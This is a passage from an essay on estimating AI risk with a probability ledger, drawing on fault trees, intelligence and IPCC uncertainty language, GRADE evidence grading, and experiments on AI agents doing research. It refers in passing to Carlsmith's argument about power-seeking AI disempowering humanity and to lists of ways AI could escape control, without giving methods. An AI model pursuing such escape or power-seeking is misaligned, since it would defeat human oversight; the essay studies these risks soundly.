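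A low product of probabilities can also discourage people from using numbers at all. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that a calculation early in the Apollo program gave an unacceptably low probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely, and that this result discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. An author who distrusts a product would do better to publish it beside a direct estimate of the conclusion's probability and look for the claim that explains the difference.

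### Why lists of possibilities can give totals that are too high

Listing the steps an event requires tends to make it seem less probable, while listing the ways it could happen tends to make it seem more probable. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the second effect in *Support Theory* (1994), which holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" therefore seems more probable than "death from an accident", although the two mean the same thing. Listing the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less probable.

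Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above". On average, they gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%. The longer list also cut the probability of gastroenteritis, which appeared on both lists, from 31% to 16%.

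In a second experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for the same heart attack patient, from death in hospital to survival for over ten years. The four averages added up to 164%, although exactly one of the outcomes had to happen. When medical students estimated the probabilities of only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%.

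The size of the effect is hard to predict. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some judgments that added up to more than 100% and others that added up to less, so an author can't correct for the effect with a fixed discount. An author can instead describe both sides in similar detail. A ledger that lists five ways for AI systems to escape control beside a single row for "safeguards work" will probably make escape look too likely.

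### Whether splitting improves estimates

Experiments have mostly tested splitting on numerical questions with known answers. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave about half of 151 people a whole problem and the rest the same problem split into parts. The people given the parts made better estimates, and their advantage was greatest when they knew little about the subject.

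MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that the benefit of splitting an estimate has limits. They collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people and measured error as a ratio, so that an estimate of half or twice the true value had an error of 2. Splitting reduced the error for five of six very large quantities. For example, the error for the yearly number of car accidents in the United States fell from 93 to 1.9.

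Splitting the large quantities gave a median gain of about fourfold, calculated by dividing one error ratio by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as roughly 20-fold, which is too high because their figure of 19.78 comes from subtracting the ratios. Splitting made the estimates worse for three of four smaller quantities. The error for the yearly number of Argentine immigrants rose from 4.9 to 47, because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole and the errors compounded.

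Splitting an argument works best when the errors in different parts tend to cancel out. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. If two estimates are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, and with six such estimates the product is about three times what it should be. AI risk arguments seem prone to this because a person's general attitude toward AI can affect every estimate. Kokotajlo, for instance, gave all six premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. He may have been right about each, but if he was too pessimistic in general, multiplying would have magnified the mistake.

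These experiments give little reason to expect that 0.285 is more accurate than a direct guess. Participants estimated quantities such as bushels of wheat, and none of them had to judge the chance of a future event assuming another had happened. The clearest gains also came with numbers too large for people to grasp intuitively, and 0.285 is not that kind of number. Splitting may help more with very small risks, where intuition is similarly poor. For claims with mid-range probabilities, the better reason to split is that it shows where people disagree, as it did with Carlsmith's reviewers.

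### How many rows to use, and how the choice can tilt a ledger

A claim is worth splitting when different evidence bears on each half, or when informed people would accept one half and dispute the other. Claims A and B meet this standard because an agent could be an excellent engineer and a poor inventor. Splitting A into writing code, running experiments and fixing errors would not, since the same test results would bear on all three. By this rule, most arguments need three to seven rows, so an author with 24 should look for rows to merge.

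Even a list of claims of reasonable length can favor one side through what its author chooses to include. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low, and he objected partly to the argument's structure. Carlsmith lists what must happen for humanity to lose power, whereas Soares thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. Suppose an author lists five things that must go right for humanity to survive and gives each a conditional probability of 0.80. The probability of survival is then about 0.33, and the probability of catastrophe is about 0.67. An author who instead lists five things that must go wrong for a catastrophe, and also gives each 0.80, gets about 0.33 for catastrophe and 0.67 for survival.

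A narrow definition of a risk can also lower the estimate by moving some dangers into another category, as a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* pointed out. Carlsmith acknowledges that his premises leave out some ways for AI systems to take power, such as a developer deploying a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to build it. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power for themselves.

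Readers are unlikely to notice these gaps unaided. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, and found that people were quite insensitive to what the diagrams left out. Presenting one branch as two also made that cause seem more important. An author can guard against omissions by adding a row for "any other route" with its own probability, even a rough one. Someone who rejects the conclusion should also draw up a rival list before seeing the author's. Carlsmith restated his argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, but kept the probabilities consistent with the original, so the new version was bound to give the same answer.

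## Stating probability and confidence separately

Ordinary words are a poor way to tell readers how probable a claim is. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalled an American intelligence estimate of March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, and the official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had worked on the estimate. Although they had all agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

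A similar phrase misled President Kennedy ten years later. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker et al., 2018) recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings of such words in a chart. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but soon gave this up because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and no reader could have inferred them from the words. For their second chart, they started with the numbers and defined five categories, such as "probable" for about 75%, give or take 12 percentage points. They reserved "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate.

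Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that a writer on uncertain affairs could convey only a general impression. One accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent admitted that they had one strong point, that many readers are poets too and will miss the meaning of a carefully chosen word. A companion article, David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms.

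### Words, bands and numbers

ICD 203 now requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to choose from a fixed list of terms, and ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies, gives each term a range of percentages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors a different list in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

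| ICD 203 term | Range | IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

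Claim B in the illustrative ledger, that agents can devise methods as good as those of human researchers, has a probability of 0.60. An intelligence analyst would call that "likely", and a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". Claim A, at 0.95, falls where two of ICD 203's bands meet, so an analyst could choose either "very likely" or "almost certain". An author who states probabilities in words therefore has to print the scale beside them.

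Bands cause more trouble when a reader has to multiply them. Suppose the author had published only the ICD 203 terms "almost certain" for A, "likely" for B and "roughly even chance" for C. The conclusion's probability could then be anywhere from 0.24 (0.95 × 0.55 × 0.45) to 0.44 (0.99 × 0.80 × 0.55). With the IPCC's terms ("very likely" for A and "about as likely as not" for B and C), it could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.44.

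The usual objection to numerical probabilities is that they are more precise than anyone's knowledge. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what the difference is between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. In the ledger, raising row B from 0.60 to 0.70 would move the conclusion from 0.285 to about 0.33. To test whether forecasters can make such distinctions, Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a band and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

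The table shows how much each of four ways of rounding increases the Brier score. Rounding to three levels corresponds to using "low", "moderate" and "high" as if they were probabilities. Rounding to two corresponds to using phrases such as "we judge", which indicate only that the writer thinks something is more likely than not.

| Forecasters | ICD 203's seven bands | Seven equal bands | Three levels | Two levels |
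|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, mean | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| All, median | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Superforecasters, mean | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Superforecasters, median | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

For most forecasters, rounding to ICD 203's bands reduces accuracy by less than 1%, so lost accuracy is a weak argument for insisting on numbers. Rounding to three levels reduces it considerably more. The percentage losses for superforecasters are very large partly because their scores were so low to begin with (lower scores are better). A forecast of 0.99 for something that then happens scores 0.0001, and rounding it to 0.75 raises the score to 0.0625, more than 600 times as high.

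Rounding a probability does the most harm near the ends of the scale. If an author is well calibrated, rounding adds the square of the shift to the expected Brier score, where lower is better. Moving claim B from 0.60 to 0.675, the middle of ICD 203's "likely" band, adds 0.006 to an expected score of 0.24, an increase of about 2%. Moving claim A from 0.95 to 0.833, the middle of the top third of the scale, adds 0.014 to an expected score of 0.0475, an increase of about 29%.

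The best evidence for rounding also comes from extreme forecasts. Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts into seven equal bands. In the lowest and highest bands, rounding slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole, though it still hurt the superforecasters. Many people seem to write 0.01 when they know only enough to write 0.07. An author who gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 100,000 should therefore show the calculation behind it.

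The study's forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the questions closed, but claims A to C have two years to run, so they may warrant less precision. About three-quarters of the study's forecasts were multiples of 5%. A ledger's author could reasonably use multiples of 0.05 as well, writing 0.60 rather than 0.62, with finer steps only below 0.05 and above 0.95.

### Two ways to define confidence

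Both institutions have a second scale for confidence. Analysts who follow ICD 203 may state a confidence level, which can depend on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that agents will probably succeed" breaks this rule, and many readers would take "low confidence" to mean that success is improbable. An analyst would have to write, "Agents will probably succeed. We have low confidence in this judgment because few groups have run the relevant tests."

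The IPCC uses ratings of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and of agreement (low, medium or high) to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues leave some freedom in how to combine the ratings, and they warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

IPCC authors usually give a finding either a likelihood or a confidence level. Under the IPCC guidance, they use likelihoods mainly for findings with high or very high confidence, and they use neither scale for findings with limited evidence and low agreement. The guidance also rules out using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

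Claim C, that developers let agents run research undirected, would probably not be given a probability under these rules. A ledger needs one, because the conclusion's probability depends on it. Its author therefore has to publish some numbers that a climate scientist would withhold, and make clear how little evidence supports them. The IPCC's treatment of findings that depend on other findings is easier to copy. IPCC authors rate the certainty of each finding separately, much as the ledger gives B and C their own rows.

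Neither institution has replaced its guidance. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, the director of national intelligence approved ICD 203 again in June 2023, and the amendments since 2015 concern training and the handling of complaints. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a workshop that February still relies on the 2010 note. One aim of the workshop was to advise on how systematic reviews of research could strengthen assessments of uncertainty.

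Researchers have since found faults in the IPCC's system. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, write that confidence statements often come from expert judgment rather than a process others could repeat. The group, which includes Michael Mastrandrea, who led the writing of the 2010 note, proposes basing the statements on systematic reviews where these exist.

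### Why confidence levels have troubled the agencies

American intelligence agencies have had similar difficulties for longer. The National Intelligence University reviewed them in a paper that covers information up to April 30, 2019, and that ODNI later released. In 2004, Congress required reviewers to check whether analysts properly expressed their uncertainty or confidence. The first version of ICD 203, in 2007, told analysts to state a confidence level but did not define one. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about the criteria for each. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that someone was deceiving them.

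Senior officials complained that they could not tell what the confidence labels meant, especially when a likelihood appeared in the same sentence. A 2013 instruction required the most important products to separate likelihood and confidence, and the 2015 version of ICD 203 extended the rule. The university's researchers concluded that the confusion continued anyway. They also reported that most products appeared to default to "moderate". If nearly every judgment has the same label, readers learn almost nothing from the label.

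In a 2017 report, American intelligence agencies assessed that Russia's president had intervened in the previous year's election to help Donald Trump. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. As Friedman and colleagues point out, the report's main judgments used none of the probability terms defined in its glossary. The National Security Agency's moderate confidence could therefore mean that it thought the claim less probable than the others did, or that it thought the claim equally probable but on weaker evidence.

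The university's paper gives the agencies four options. They could reinforce confidence levels with one clear definition and test it before adopting it. They could also refine the concept, replace it, or do nothing. The researchers did not choose an option and asked readers for their views. But they suspected that the concept itself was at fault, in which case clearer instructions would not be enough.

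Their own example supports that suspicion. They offer "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment" as a nonsensical pair of sentences. The pair is nonsensical if low confidence means that the analyst might easily change their mind by tonight, but it can be sensible if low confidence means only that the analyst has little direct evidence. A doctor can be almost certain that a patient does not have a rare disease before running any tests, because so few people have it.

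### Three meanings of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" covers three separate things. The first is the reliability of the available evidence, which they define by how much a judgment depends on evidence about the case rather than on the analyst's prior beliefs. The doctor above has low confidence in this sense. The second is the range of reasonable opinion, or how far apart sensible people's probabilities could be. The third is responsiveness to new information, or how much the analyst expects further study to change the probability. An analyst who expects little change has high confidence in this sense.

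Two presidents' decisions show how probability and confidence can differ. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush about a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden had no real doubt that it was part of a weapons program, but his analysts could not find the rest of such a program, so he gave the judgment low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, saying that his policy required an imminent threat. Waiting also carried little risk, because the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon and the agencies could keep watching it. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

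In the fall of 2010, officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Morell said his experience with the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama first asked for more information. By the spring of 2011, the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and every week of delay gave the people in the compound another chance to leave, so he ordered the raid.

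According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that changed between the fall and the spring. The evidence was still circumstantial and the experts still disagreed, but waiting would no longer bring useful new information. The single label "low confidence" would have fit both cases and could have been used to support opposite decisions.

These accounts draw heavily on officials' memoirs, and neither president based his decision on the intelligence alone. Reliability is also hard to rate. For example, Friedman and Zeckhauser write in one place that analysts had no reliable evidence about al-Kibar's military purpose, but in another that the evidence about al-Kibar was more reliable than the evidence about Abbottabad.

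Ordinary people can keep the three meanings apart, at least roughly. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 people recruited online to each estimate the probability of ten political events, such as Congress passing gun control legislation by the end of 2016. For each event, they also rated on a five-point scale how much reliable information they had, how far reasonable people could differ, and how much their answer could change with further study. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and a quarter of the time their ratings differed by three points or more. The differences were also systematic, with participants rating their answers on gun control, for instance, as especially unlikely to change. Friedman and Zeckhauser did not check whether the people who expected to change their minds were the ones who later did.

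### How far a probability could move

Responsiveness is the most useful of the three for a ledger because it is about revision. A reader who sees 0.60 in row B can use it to decide whether to come back in a year or treat the figure as the best anyone will get before 2028. It is also naturally expressed as a probability range for the next entry in the ledger, such as "between 0.30 and 0.80 a year from now", which is much more specific than "low confidence".

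An author can work out such a range by listing the evidence that is likely to arrive. In the earlier example, a laboratory's test of agents on a hard research question had a 0.50 chance of success if claim B is true and 0.25 if it is false. Suppose laboratories run three such tests by the end of 2027, and the results are independent once we know whether B is true.

| Successes in three tests (illustrative) | Chance of this result | Probability of B afterward |
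|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.92 |

The author therefore has about a 92% chance of ending 2027 with a figure between 0.31 and 0.80. The average of the four possible figures, weighted by their chances, is still 0.60. If the tests used similar questions or the same model, their results would tend to agree, and the author would learn less from three of them than this table suggests.

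The range need not be symmetrical. If the next test could only raise the probability of claim A from 0.95 to 0.99 or lower it to 0.55, the author would have to expect the rise about ten times in eleven. The probability of a nearly certain claim usually rises slightly but occasionally falls a long way, and a label such as "high confidence" hides the possibility of a large fall.

Responsiveness depends on what people will do to learn more. If the laboratories canceled their tests, the range for B would shrink even though nobody had learned anything. An author should therefore state the date the range applies to and the work it assumes. Under ICD 203, analysts should also name indicators that would alter their judgments, where appropriate, and a range shows roughly how much those indicators could matter.

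An author who sets both the range and the future probability can cheat by refusing to revise the probability, so that it stays within any range they gave. Other forecasters can check for this by setting their own probabilities for the same claims on the same dates. If the author predicted large changes, and the other forecasters then made large changes while the author made none, the author was probably being stubborn.

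### Entries for claims A to C

The illustrative ledger should record the three meanings of confidence separately instead of using a general confidence level. The evidence grade already covers reliability. A range beside the probability can cover responsiveness, and a short note can cover disagreement where there is a lot of it. In the table below, the author gives a probability of about 0.90 that each figure will be within its range on December 31, 2027.

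| Claim (illustrative) | Probability now | Range at the end of 2027 | Evidence grade | Note on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Agents can do a research project's engineering unaided | 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.99 | Moderate | Little |
| B. Given A, agents can devise methods as good as those of human researchers on questions new to them | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.80 | Low | Depends on which tests people trust |
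| C. Given A and B, developers let agents run research undirected | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | Very low | A critic gives 0.20 |

Claim A needs a number because its probability falls on the border between two of ICD 203's bands. Its range extends further below that number than above it, since the author would learn more from an unexpected failure than from another success. The range for claim B comes from the three tests.

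Row C combines the weakest evidence with one of the narrowest ranges. The range is narrow because the author expects to know little more about C in a year, so the figure should not move much. Kent described a similar judgment, in which an analyst who sees a foreign airfield may have to estimate whether its owners will lengthen the runway, although they may not have decided yet. Developers may likewise not have decided how much freedom to give agents that don't exist yet, and tests of what agents can do will not reveal the decision. The evidence grade has to stay beside the range because a reader who saw only the narrow range might think the author knew a great deal.

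The 0.50 also needs a reason. If the author chose it only because it is halfway between 0 and 1, the IPCC's warning applies, and the author should say so in the note. If the author thinks competition pushes developers toward undirected research about as strongly as safety requirements hold them back, the note should include that argument, so that the critic who prefers 0.20 can say which half is wrong. When several people write a ledger together, each can write down an individual assessment before the group discusses it, a precaution Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

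The ranges show that new evidence about B is likely to change the conclusion most. Moving B across its range, with A and C fixed, changes the conclusion's probability from 0.14 to 0.38. Doing the same with C changes it only from 0.23 to 0.34, and with A from about 0.26 to 0.30. A government that could postpone an expensive decision until 2028 would have good reason to wait if its choice depended on B, and much less reason if it depended on C.

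The author can follow ICD 203's rule in prose by using separate sentences: "Agents will probably be able to devise methods as good as those of human researchers (0.60). The evidence for this is low-grade. Tests due by the end of 2027 could move the figure to between 0.30 and 0.80." In the table, all of this should stay in one row. Kent's office once had to publish figures that rested almost entirely on assumptions. It worried that the tables would get separated from the warnings in the text, so it printed the warning in red across the tables.

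## Grading the evidence behind each claim

In the illustrative ledger, the evidence is moderate for claim A, low for B and very low for C, but readers can't check those labels unless the author states the rules for assigning them. Medicine has had such rules since 2004, in the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers use it to rate all the research on one effect of a treatment, such as preventing strokes.

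### How GRADE works

A grader begins with the design of the studies. Randomized trials start at "high" because researchers assign the treatment at random, so the groups are unlikely to differ in other ways that matter. Observational studies start at "low" because patients and doctors choose the treatment, and healthier people may choose it more often.

The grader then looks for reasons to raise or lower the grade. *The Extent of the Use of GRADE in Campbell Systematic Reviews* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five reasons to lower it and three to raise it. A problem usually lowers the grade by one level, or by two if it is very serious.

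| Reason | Effect | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Lowers | Flaws that push results one way, such as patients knowing who got the real drug |
| Inconsistency | Lowers | Results that differ between studies for no known reason |
| Indirectness | Lowers | Patients, treatments or outcomes other than the ones in question |
| Imprecision | Lowers | Too few patients to rule out a very different effect |
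| Publication bias | Lowers | Signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished |
| Large effect | Raises | An effect too big for the likely flaws to explain |
| Dose-response gradient | Raises | More of the treatment going with more of the effect |
| Opposing confounding | Raises | Likely distortions that would have hidden the effect rather than created it |

Suppose several trials found that a painkiller works, but the patients knew whether they were taking the real drug, and all of them were adults. A doctor who wants to treat a child would start by grading the evidence high, then lower the grade one level for bias and one for indirectness, which brings it to low. A third serious problem would bring it to very low, the bottom of the scale.

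Graders usually raise a grade only when the evidence comes from observational studies without serious flaws. For example, studies found that babies who slept on their fronts were about four times as likely to die suddenly as babies who slept on their backs. Ordinary differences between families are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so a grader can raise the grade above "low" even though nobody ran a trial.

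### What a grade means

GRADE's developers published one set of definitions in 2004. Balshem, Helfand and colleagues gave a different set in 2011.

| Grade | Early definition | Later definition |
|---|---|---|
| High | Further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate | The true effect is close to the estimate |
| Moderate | Further research is likely to affect confidence and may change the estimate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different |
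| Low | Further research is very likely to affect confidence and is likely to change the estimate | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | Any estimate is very uncertain | The true effect is probably substantially different |

The early definitions were forecasts about research, while the later ones describe how good the present estimate is. The two can lead to different grades when nobody is going to do more research. A weak estimate for a very rare disease may stay unchanged for decades because no one can find enough patients for another trial.

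*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) describes guidance from a United States health agency that defines a grade by both how close a finding is to the true effect and how likely it is to remain stable. Researchers have tested whether grades do predict stability.

A ledger's author should use the later definition, because the range beside each probability already shows how far it might move. Row C, which combines very weak evidence with a narrow range, would make no sense under the earlier definition.

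The later definition also needs some adapting, because a claim such as B has no "true effect" for an estimate to be close to. A grade can show how much of the probability comes from evidence about the claim and how much from the author's general judgment. A high grade means that the evidence tests the claim itself and has no serious flaw, while a very low grade means that the probability is mostly judgment.

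### How well graders agree

GRADE's first users often disagreed. In a pilot study by Atkins, Briss and colleagues (2005), 17 people graded the evidence on 12 medical questions. Their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.82 depending on the question, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues reported better results in 2013. They trained 10 students and 15 members of the GRADE working group, who rated 16 outcomes first by overall impression and then by GRADE's steps. The reliability of two raters using impressions was 0.31 for the students and 0.27 for the members, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.66 and 0.72 with GRADE. Letting pairs of raters discuss their grades and agree on one did not improve reliability further.

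Some of that gain may have come from reviewing the same evidence twice, and many of the participants had helped to build the system. Still, the members' impressions agreed no better than the students', so most of their agreement seems to have come from the steps rather than expertise. People grading AI evidence have far fewer worked examples and will probably agree less. Two people should therefore grade each row separately, and the ledger should show both grades if they differ.

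Authors should also expect low grades. Lian and colleagues found that only 46 of 234 reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social programs in fields such as education and crime, used GRADE. One of those misapplied it by grading individual studies instead of the body of evidence. *Evidence certainty in neonatology* (Varrio, De Luca and Kuitunen, 2025) reports a similar count for treatments of newborns in reviews by Cochrane, a medical research organization.

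| Outcomes graded | Number | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell reviews, all | 858 | 4% | 20% | 34% | 43% |
| Campbell, randomized trials only | 579 | 5% | 25% | 39% | 31% |
| Campbell, other studies only | 134 | 1% | 2% | 16% | 81% |
| Cochrane reviews on newborns | 443 | 2% | 20% | 44% | 34% |

The Campbell grades can't be blamed only on the messiness of social research, since medicine for newborns did no better, and its reviews of drugs had the largest share of very low grades. Study design affected grades much more than subject did. The graders of the Campbell reviews lowered grades 1,836 times and raised them only 24 times.

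Most rows in a ledger on AI risk will therefore be marked low or very low. An author can keep those labels from becoming as uninformative as the intelligence agencies' "moderate confidence" by printing the reasons for each grade. For example, a reader who sees "Low, because the tests used only three research questions" knows that the claim needs testing on more questions.

### Adapting the steps to AI

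GRADE starts evidence at a higher level when the method rules out other explanations. By the same logic, evidence about AI can start at high if someone set a task and observed the result. Records of events, forecasts and trends can start at low, and theory alone at very low. AI evidence has no agreed grading standard, so an author who uses these levels has to publish them with the ledger.

| Evidence | Starts at | Bias | Inconsistency | Indirectness | Imprecision |
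|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | High | Models saw the answers in training, or the scoring is faulty | Similar benchmarks rank models differently | Tasks are easier to score than real work | Few tasks, or scores near the maximum |
| Controlled experiments on models | High | Judges know which work is AI's, or poor tools hide ability | Other models or setups behave differently | Artificial settings or outdated models | Few runs or questions |
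| Incidents in deployment | Low | Companies choose what to disclose | Accounts of the event conflict | Models or safeguards have changed since | A few cases, with no count of uneventful runs |
| Expert surveys | Low | Respondents have a stake in the answer | Answers change with the wording | Experts on building AI forecast its social effects | Few respondents or widely spread answers |
| Trend extrapolation | Low | The analyst picks a convenient starting date | Different measures give different trends | The measure is not the ability in the claim | Few data points |
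| Theoretical argument | Very low | The assumptions contain the conclusion | Equally careful arguments conflict | Idealized agents differ from real systems | The argument gives a direction but no size |

A mathematical proof is graded very low as evidence for a claim about the world. The proof can be certain, but the claim also depends on whether real AI systems meet the proof's assumptions, which the proof can't establish.

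Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, start with a high evidence grade but are often marked down. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the research group Epoch AI had rated one benchmark "verified" and three "flawed", and lacked enough information to judge four others. Benchmark evidence is just as often indirect. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. When they gave models real tasks from their own workplace, the best two scored 65% on average.

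The benchmarks closest to claims A and B also often lack a good human score for comparison. METR (2026) found that most tests of agents' ability to improve AI training had no human score, or only one from people who had worked for 8 or 40 hours. An agent that beats such a score may still do worse than people given more time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so evidence about the newest models may deserve lower grades than evidence about older ones.

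Claims that extrapolate a trend start with a grade of low because trends can change abruptly. Pretraining loss, for example, measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that a logarithmic version of this measure fell by about 0.022 a year at OpenAI from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. An analyst who had extended the older trend would soon have underestimated the rate of decline by a factor of seven. An earlier break came in April 2024, when, according to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to grow 90% faster.

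The loss trend is also indirect evidence, because loss leaves out what models learn afterward through reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models had nearly the same loss but improved from 130 to 133 to 140 on Anthropic's own capability index.

The three reasons for raising a grade also have counterparts. An effect is large if an agent succeeds in every run at something no earlier model could do. There is a dose-response gradient if results improve steadily as agents get more time or computing power. Success despite a handicap, such as faulty tools, corresponds to opposing confounding, because the handicap makes the ability harder to detect.

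### Claim A: engineering

The best evidence for claim A comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments to write its own paper, which one of the original authors then graded. Because nobody had published the answers, the agent could not look them up or have learned them in training.

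The agents handled the engineering, including repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agent, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for clearer writing. Only the bug fix bears on claim A, and an author would have to decide whether "unaided" allows it.

This is a controlled experiment, so its evidence grade starts at high. The judges knew that an AI system had written the papers, but this matters little here because logs show whether an experiment ran. The claim's 2028 deadline is not a problem either, since agents are unlikely to lose the ability by then.

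The main weakness is imprecision, because the evidence covers only two projects. An agent that could manage the engineering of only 22% of projects would have about a 5% chance of managing both (0.22 × 0.22). This lowers the grade by one level, to moderate. If claim A were that agents succeed on most projects, rather than that they are capable of succeeding, having only two projects would justify lowering the grade by two levels.

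Other evidence points the opposite way. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours. Staff close at hand may step in when an agent would have recovered alone, so this figure doesn't show that the agents would have failed without help. A stricter grader might still call the results inconsistent and downgrade claim A to low.

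Kirgis and colleagues also surveyed twelve collaborators before the experiment. Nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, which did not happen. The collaborators work on AI research, evaluation and policy and knew the setup in detail. Since most of them still predicted wrongly, surveys about events years away deserve their low starting grade.

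### Claim B: new methods

The same two papers did badly as research. One judge scored the agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other scored it 1, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed ideas much like the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak experiments. Their own AI reviewers repeatedly criticized the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course.

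*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more precise test by Epoch AI. It used a training technique, recently invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper about it. Each was instructed to devise a new technique that would beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

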